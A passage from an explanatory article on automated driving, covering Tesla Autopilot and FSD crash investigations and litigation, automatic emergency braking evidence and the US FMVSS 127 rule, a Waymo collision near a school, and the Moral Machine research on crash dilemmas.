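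Drivers taking over from automation need less time to avoid a collision than to return to normal driving. *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction* cites earlier research in which 5 seconds was usually enough for a driver to avoid a collision, while 3 seconds was highly critical. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* suggests that this is because drivers ordinarily steer where they look, and automatic steering breaks that link.

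Bainbridge thought that if a process could fail within seconds, engineers should make it respond automatically and reliably. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build it. Level 2 driving fails that test whenever the car makes a sudden mistake in traffic.

### Hazards in plain view

Tesla's crash records show the same lapses on real roads. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly on at the time or shortly before. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people.

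For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 cases, and for 10 seconds or more in 19 of those. Drivers braked less than a second before impact, or not at all, in 82 percent of the crashes with data on their response. Many had satisfied Tesla's attention check. These figures show that the failures were mostly not due to slow reflexes. They don't measure how often drivers fail as supervisors, because a driver who takes over in time leaves no crash to investigate.

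Another 55 crashes probably happened because drivers switched off Autosteer without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

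### The Key Largo crash

One of these crashes led to the first US verdict holding Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped a phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

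McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and the car didn't brake. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash and that McGee had accepted the blame from the start. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its marketing had led them to trust it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video that Tesla had staged, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

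In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67 percent of the blame on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough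 to deserve punishment, especially as the jury blamed the driver more. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, Electrek reports, but its sponsor can file it again.

Tesla's best argument is the driver's use of the accelerator, since someone who did the same in an ordinary car would probably crash too. But few people in an ordinary car would take their eyes off the road for so long at that speed, and Tesla had good reason to expect that some Autopilot users would. Splitting the blame seems reasonable, but the $200 million punishment is much more debatable.

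### Recalls and investigations

Tesla recalled its Autopilot software in December 2023 because the software's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and nearly 99 percent had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards* reports that the update made visual alerts more prominent and added extra checks when a driver used Autosteer away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autosteer. Tesla issued the recall without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis.

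Within five months, NHTSA was questioning whether the remedy worked. It knew of at least 20 crashes in updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That number is weak evidence by itself, given two million cars. It is more worrying that, with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's staff could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it, Auto Dealer Today reports, so that part may not restrain the people most likely to misuse the system.

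NHTSA's newer investigations concern FSD. One, opened in October 2025, examines cars that broke traffic laws. Carrier Management (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases a Tesla ran a red light and crashed.

The other concerns how FSD performs in poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and wrote software to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the camera image, so that the car could warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software either didn't detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, but estimated that the update might have affected only three of the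 nine crashes.

Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a supervisor can't correct a failure that looks like normal operation. A driver squinting into a low sun might guess that the glare is affecting the cameras too. But if the car keeps driving smoothly and the screen shows no warning, the driver has good reason to think the cameras are still detecting the road.

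### Whether it prevents crashes

Tesla says that cars using FSD have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), reports that the company currently claims nine times fewer, and disputes that claim.

Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly notify the company only when an airbag or similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that US police record, and a damaged antenna or weak phone signal can prevent the car from reporting even a severe crash. Counting only airbag crashes is fair if the human rate is counted the same way, as in Waymo's comparison, but missing reports lower Tesla's rate without lowering the human rate.

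The kind of road matters too. According to Motorhead, 42 percent of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that people have one serious crash per million miles on highways and three per million on other roads, and drive 70 percent of their miles off the highway. They would average 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system exactly as safe as people on each type of road would average 1.84 with FSD's mix, and so would look 23 percent safer. Road type alone therefore can't explain a ninefold difference, but Teslas are also newer than most cars, and drivers may avoid FSD in the conditions where they trust it least.

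Motorhead also counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. It argues that crashes are increasing faster than mileage. The move towards city streets could partly explain this.

A more basic problem is that Tesla's rate measures the car and driver together, so FSD's record looks better when a driver brakes for a red light the system missed. Buyers need to know how the same car and driver would do without the system, and nobody has published a good comparison for Tesla. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared Nissans and BMWs with and without partial automation and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. Their president, David Harkey, said it was a convenience, like heated seats, rather than a safety feature.

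People continue to die in crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three new cases in federal records in November. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported another, in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. A system being on doesn't mean it caused the crash, and the public can't find out whether it did because the published records leave out the details.

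### Removing the supervisor

If people supervise badly, a company can improve their supervision or remove the need for it. Tesla is trying to do the latter with its taxis. In June 2025 it put about a dozen Model Ys on the streets of Austin, each with an employee in the front seat to watch the car (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). By August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without these employees (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026).

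Tesla announced in July 2026 that its taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is a short distance for judging safety. At the rate IIHS used for human drivers in Austin, people would have had about 1.3 crashes worth reporting to the police over the same mileage, with roughly a one in four chance of having none. "Notable" is also Tesla's own word, and it could exclude many minor collisions.

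On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Nobody inside can take over, so a passenger can't be blamed for failing to. US carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has manual controls. According to DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026), Tesla maintains that those rules don't apply to the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla's certification relied on treating standards as inapplicable. It concerns whether the car is legal to sell, not how well it drives.

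A petition that NHTSA received later that month does concern the driving. It alleges that Tesla's taxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and it links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency opened its review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so it hasn't yet found a defect. If the videos are accurate, this would resemble Waymo's trouble with school buses.

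Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). This is probably less serious than it sounds, because four happened in driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. A crash rate can't be calculated without the Cybercabs' mileage. Some reports also describe events that few people would call a crash. In September a Model Y taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers later claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

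Tesla still has human supervisors, but some of them now work remotely. Tesla reported four robotaxi crashes in the summer of 2026, and NHTSA's records list one as a collision under a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports and questions whether the taxis qualify as Level 4. Occasional remote driving doesn't settle that question, because a Level 4 car only has to reach a safe stop by itself, and a person may then move it. But a person driving remotely has to judge the car's speed and surroundings from a video feed.

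## Emergency braking: decisions in under a second

Automatic emergency braking reverses Tesla's division of labour. A person drives, and the car brakes only when a crash is a second or two away. This suits both better, because software can monitor an empty motorway without the lapses of a bored driver and can brake before a driver has moved a foot. It is the strongest case for handing a decision to a machine, since nobody could decide in time.

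### Time to collision

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* describes a system that uses sensors together to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver hasn't. The basic measure is time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

At 50 km/h, a stationary car 28 metres ahead is two seconds away. If the car ahead is moving at 30 km/h in the same direction, the gap closes at 5.6 metres a second and the time to collision rises to five seconds. The software repeats this calculation many times a second and can allow for the other car's braking. As the time to collision shrinks, a typical system warns the driver, then brakes hard if the driver does nothing. Many systems also add braking force when the driver brakes too gently.

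A vehicle that needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h must start braking about one second before it would otherwise collide. At 100 km/h it needs four times the distance and must start braking two seconds before.

Swerving two metres sideways takes roughly a second at either speed, so at 100 km/h a driver can still steer round an obstacle for about a second after it has become too late to stop. A system that waits until the driver can no longer steer round the obstacle will hit it, though at a lower speed, while one that brakes early enough to stop will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. Carmakers' main objection to the US rule on emergency braking comes from this trade-off.

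### The first 20 metres

Traffic engineers often assume that a surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds to start braking. A machine might take 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 17 metres in the 1.2 seconds between the two.

| | Human driver | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 21 m | 4 m |
| Braking distance | 14 m | 14 m |
| Total | 35 m | 18 m |

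If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the machine stops just short of them, while the human driver hits them at 50 km/h before braking.

An alert driver who expects trouble can react in under a second, and the machine reacts in 0.3 seconds only if it recognises the pedestrian straight away. But even a slower machine would react much sooner than a driver looking at a phone. The car also rarely has to choose between victims, because it brakes without leaving its lane.

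### Results on the road

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US government. Its study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. It found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes, about 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash that emergency braking or lane-keeping systems are meant to prevent.

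Nobody knows how far each of those cars had driven, so the analysts used quasi-induced exposure. This method estimates how much a group of cars is on the road by counting crashes that emergency braking can't affect, such as being hit from behind. Relative to the number of those crashes, cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the reduction was 55 percent.

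The technology has also improved, with newer systems reducing all rear-end crashes by 53 percent, up from 44 percent with older ones. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, puts the reduction in rear-end injury crashes at up to 60 percent, with the best results in models from 2021 to 2023. The data count every car built with the feature, even if its owner had switched it off, so a system that is always on may do slightly better.

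These results are far better than any that researchers have found for Level 2 driver assistance. They are also easier to trust than a single company's figures, because competing carmakers pooled their data and MITRE analyzed it.

People outside cars have benefited much less. PARTS found only 8.5 percent fewer injury crashes in which the front of a single vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. For fatal or serious crashes of this kind, the estimated reduction was 10 percent, with a wide margin of error. The back of a car is a large, familiar shape that usually moves predictably, while a pedestrian is small, can turn at any moment and may appear from behind a van when it is too late to stop.

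Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found a larger benefit in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), which used nearly 1,500 crashes. Cars with pedestrian braking hit pedestrians about 27 percent less often. Some of the difference may be because PARTS also included cyclists, whom many early systems weren't designed to recognise.

Cicchino found no benefit from pedestrian braking on dark roads without street lights, which matters because about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Streetsblog USA's *Study Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Fail at Deadliest Crash Speeds* (2022) adds bad weather and speeds above 50 mph to the conditions in which it made no difference. PARTS's *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce* (2022) found that braking for other cars still worked well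 in poor light, presumably because cars have lamps and reflectors.

Some newer cars brake for pedestrians in the dark much more reliably than others. In night tests that IIHS published in January 2025, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 each hit a pedestrian dummy in more than 80 percent of runs, while a Subaru Forester hit it once. The Honda and the Mazda were less likely to slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' jackets, which help human drivers see pedestrians.

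### Braking for nothing

A carmaker could make the system respond to more pedestrians at night by having it brake on weaker evidence, but this would also cause more false alarms. Real emergencies are so rare that even an accurate detector can cause many needless stops.

Suppose a car passes 100,000 people, parked cars, signs and other objects in a year, and one of them is about to cause a crash. Its emergency braking system recognises 99 percent of real emergencies and wrongly brakes for one harmless object in 1,000. The system will almost certainly brake for the real emergency, but it will also brake for harmless objects about 100 times that year, or roughly twice a week, and most owners would soon switch it off.

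Reducing this to one needless stop in ten years requires a detector that is wrong about only one harmless object in a million. One way to get there is to brake only when a camera and a radar agree. If each is wrong about one harmless object in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one in a million. But the car then misses any emergency that either sensor misses. If each sensor misses 1 percent in daylight, the car misses about 2 percent. If the camera misses 40 percent of pedestrians on a dark road, the car misses at least 40 percent, however good the radar is.

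Engineers can also make the car wait for more evidence, as Uber did with a one-second delay before hard braking in its test cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during each tenth of a second of delay.

Needless braking has led to several federal investigations. In 2019 NHTSA began examining about 554,000 Nissan Rogues after drivers complained that the cars braked with nothing in the way. Nissan had already told its dealers that railway crossings, bridges and low traffic lights could set the system off. These contain large pieces of metal, which reflect radar strongly.

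In February 2022 the agency opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs based on 278 complaints, and two years later it widened the inquiry to nearly three million vehicles. Honda suggested that some owners hadn't understood the system's limits. That may be true of some complaints, but a driver can tell that the road was empty without understanding radar.

The original complaints amount to about one for every 6,000 Hondas, and many drivers whose cars brake needlessly won't report it. Even so, a system that prevents half of rear-end crashes almost certainly prevents many more injuries than it causes. But it can injure people who were driving well, or whoever was behind them.

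### Standard 127

Emergency braking spread through the US market without a legal requirement. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. In 2026 they met the last target, which included heavier pickups and vans. The promise required only modest braking. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph and then hit the obstacle would pass.

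NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in May 2024, is much tougher. It requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Stopping from 62 mph takes about six times the distance needed at 25 mph. The brakes must also activate at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

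The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, asked NHTSA to reconsider. It argued that available technology could not reliably avoid all contact at up to 62 mph, and that cars would have to brake so early that drivers behind might run into them. The second argument has some force, given how late a driver can still swerve at high speed.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), NHTSA made only small changes to the standard. It clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian test and denied the petitioners' other requests. A 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had avoided hitting the vehicle ahead in NHTSA's tests, which gave the agency evidence that the speed requirement was achievable.

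The standard includes two tests for false alarms. A car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking sharply. Passing these tests rules out some obvious faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. By the rule of three, a carmaker would need about three million harmless encounters without a needless stop to show that its system brakes needlessly in fewer than one in a million.

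The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the new administration froze the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that carmakers did not know whether the rule would take effect or in what form. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to keep the standard but move the deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The legal deadline is still 2029 until NHTSA makes the change final.

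NHTSA has moved closer to the carmakers' position. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking and its dangers.

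Cathy Chase, who leads the US road safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objects to the extension in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez reports that the group calls it "an unnecessary delay" and finds it odd that the same department is hurrying driverless cars onto the road, since they also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Waymo carries lidar and other sensors that would add a lot to the price of a family car. But the difference between the Subaru and the Honda suggests that ordinary cars could improve a lot, and a later deadline gives carmakers less reason to hurry. By NHTSA's own estimate, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, if the cars could otherwise have met the standard on time.

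### A child in Santa Monica

A fast reaction is most useful when danger appears without warning, as it did for a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into 24th Street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

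Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It calculates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. If Waymo's model is right, the car's reaction probably spared the girl a much worse injury.

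The comparison begins when the girl appears, with the human driver already going 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been going that fast. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the investigation, the agency notes that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". A careful driver who saw all this might have slowed down before any child stepped out.

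The Waymo was well within the 25 mph speed limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and going 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to about 6, so the square fell from 289 to 36, a loss of 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so with the same warning and the same brakes, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

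Waymo has since developed a better way to study this question. Its older model of an attentive driver represents when a person would react to a threat. A newer model, which Waymo (2026) developed with Delft University of Technology, can also represent how a competent driver anticipates and avoids danger. Waymo didn't mention the Santa Monica crash when it announced the newer model, but running the model on that street would show whether such a driver would have slowed down.

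NHTSA has also asked how Waymo's cars identify school zones and groups of children, and how often they drive through such zones. Waymo has replied, but its answers aren't public. More caution would delay trips only slightly. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 along 200 metres of street outside a school adds about three and a half seconds.

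## The Moral Machine experiment: choosing who is put at risk

Much of the public debate about driverless cars concerns an imaginary car whose brakes have failed. There are people in the road ahead, and the car can avoid them only by swerving and killing someone else.

The Moral Machine experiment uses versions of the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. *Humans, machines, and double standards* describes the usual form, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and diverting it onto a sidetrack would kill one worker. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would generally divert it, while people who believe in a strict duty not to kill may refuse.

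Lawyers discussed similar cases much earlier. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) quotes a 1915 case from the German jurist Josef Kohler, in which a driver can't stop in time and can only steer towards one person or another. Kohler asked whether a court should punish the driver afterwards. A programmer's problem is different because they decide calmly, long before any crash, and the decision applies to every car that runs the software.

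### Forty million decisions

In June 2016 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a game called the Moral Machine online. Players saw two possible outcomes of the same accident and clicked on the one they preferred. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car.

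In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the car's passengers were at risk, and whether the car had to swerve to save a group. Players got 13 dilemmas at a time, drawn from about 26 million possibilities.

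The team used conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of one feature by averaging over all the others. For example, the game decided at random who was crossing legally, so young and old characters did so about equally often. If players still spared the young more often, the reason had to be age. The gap was 49 percentage points, so players choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger one about three times in four. The gap doesn't measure how many people hold this view, because it would be the same if three-quarters of players always spared the young or if every player did so three-quarters of the time.

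Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people crossing legally and, to some extent, women, fit people and people of higher status. They only slightly preferred pedestrians to passengers.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three broad groups. The Western group covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one, where players also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Players in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. A carmaker that followed local preferences would therefore need different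 rules for its cars in Germany and France.

### A car that people admire but won't buy

Three members of the team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already found a problem with asking people what a car should do. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports their six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

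People were much less keen to own such a car. Asked to imagine riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers. Most also opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

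This is a social dilemma, in which people agree on what everyone should do but each has a reason to do something else. Governments often solve such dilemmas with a law, but Bonnefon and colleagues worried that a law in this case could lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent ten more each year. If the law delayed the cars by a month, about 830 more people would die, and it would take about 83 years for the law to save as many.

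The surveys date from 2015, when nobody could buy a driverless car, and the researchers expected that opinions might change. Since then, driverless cars have been introduced mostly as taxis. Someone who orders a Waymo doesn't choose how it is programmed and probably never asks, so the company mainly makes that choice. But the company still has a reason to favour its customers over everyone else on the road.

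### Rare cases and uncertain outcomes

Critics of the Moral Machine often point out that its dilemmas almost never happen. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that safer cars may make them rarer still. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They also think society should agree beforehand on how to resolve such dilemmas, however rare they are. Bonnefon and colleagues add that with millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will occur.

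They are right that a car will do something in such a case, whether or not anyone has written a rule for it. But a simple default, such as braking hard and staying in lane, would cover it without ranking people. A more elaborate rule can save lives only in the rare cases where it works better than the default, and engineers could use the time needed to write it to help cars detect pedestrians at night.

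A more serious difficulty is that the game removed uncertainty by telling players exactly who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, but they needed the simplification to keep the study manageable.

Suppose a real car can brake in its lane, with a 40 percent chance of hitting one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 10 percent chance of hitting two people on the pavement. Braking would hit 0.4 people on average and swerving 0.2, so swerving looks better. But if the chance of hitting the two people is actually 25 percent, swerving would hit 0.5 on average, which is worse than braking. The right choice depends on an estimate the software must make in a fraction of a second, about people it may only just have detected. A camera can often distinguish a child from an adult, but it can't reliably tell whether someone is a doctor or an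 executive.

### Whose preferences count

The players chose to take part, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To check whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the US answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education. The preferences kept their direction and order, except for the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. So the large share of young men in the sample probably doesn't explain the results, although reweighting can't correct for whatever attitudes led people to play.

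The team also suggests that its players resemble the people most likely to use driverless cars first. Even if they do, this is a poor reason to rely on their answers, because people who never use the cars will still have to cross the road in front of them.

Even a perfect sample of public opinion wouldn't settle what is right. *Machine Ethics* objects that we don't teach children ethics by telling them to imitate the majority. Awad and colleagues largely accept this. They say public preferences shouldn't necessarily decide policy, but policymakers should know about them because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules offend them. This more modest claim survives the objection, since a survey can help predict a backlash without showing that it would be justified. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a compromise, favoured by some researchers, that combines ordinary people's intuitions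 with expert judgement.

### The missing option

Players also had no way to indicate that age or gender shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. Some had to choose a group to save, and 87.7 percent of them saved women over men. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 percent of them did.

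The Moral Machine team replied that the wording made equality too attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third option, they pointed out, could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Support for equality was still 92.6 percent for gender.

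The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who used sliders to set how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Each slider started at a position based on the player's earlier choices. That starting position may have influenced the answers, but the results were similar when the team counted only the sliders that players had moved.

| Feature | Choices in the game | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Sliders |
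|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | About 80% chose equality | Favoured the young |
| Gender | Favoured women | 98% chose equality | Equality most common |
| Social status | Favoured higher status | Equality most common | Equality most common |
| Crossing legally | Favoured the lawful | Equality most common at first; 53% favoured the lawful under the second wording | Favoured the lawful |

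The two teams therefore agree that most people don't want cars to consider gender or social status. They still disagree about age, where people's answers seem to depend on how researchers ask the question. Under both methods, people wanted cars to save more lives.

### Passing a cyclist

Driverless cars make moral choices far more often in ordinary driving, when they decide how fast to go and how much room to leave, than in crash dilemmas like the Moral Machine's. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's creators, gave Inside Science the example of a car's position in its lane. The position seems to raise no ethical question on any one trip, but over millions of trips "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die". Shariff and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

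Suppose a fleet of cars overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year on two-lane roads. Each car can leave the cyclist 1 metre or 1.5 metres of space. The wider pass is safer for the cyclist but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. A car can also wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear and then leave 1.5 metres. The table gives invented figures for the number of people seriously injured each year.

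| | Pass at 1 metre | Pass at 1.5 metres | Wait, then pass at 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| People in cars | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 4 |

If the company considers only the first two options, it will choose 1 metre to protect its passengers or 1.5 metres to minimise total injuries. The wider pass prevents five injuries to cyclists and causes two to people in cars. The risk on any single pass is tiny, but over the year the setting determines who gets hurt, even though nobody chooses a particular victim.

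Waiting is safest for everyone, but it takes time. If it adds an average of two seconds to each pass, the delays come to about 56,000 hours a year. Compared with passing at 1.5 metres straight away, waiting prevents two injuries, so preventing each one takes about 28,000 hours, or just over three years of one person's time. That seems a reasonable amount of waiting to prevent a serious injury, especially as thousands of people would share it. But the passengers are the ones who wait, and they are the company's customers, so this is a milder version of the dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found.

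Slowing down near pedestrians is similar. It delays passengers but usually makes nobody less safe, so it is much easier to justify than shifting risk from one person to another. Traffic law also limits the company's choices. German drivers, for example, must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists in towns and 2 metres elsewhere.

### Rules in Germany and Europe

Germany was the first country to issue official ethical guidelines for driverless cars. The government appointed 14 experts, including a former constitutional court judge, a bishop and car industry executives. Their report, the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under these rules, cars should drive defensively so that dilemmas don't arise, and should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. If an accident is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish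 between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

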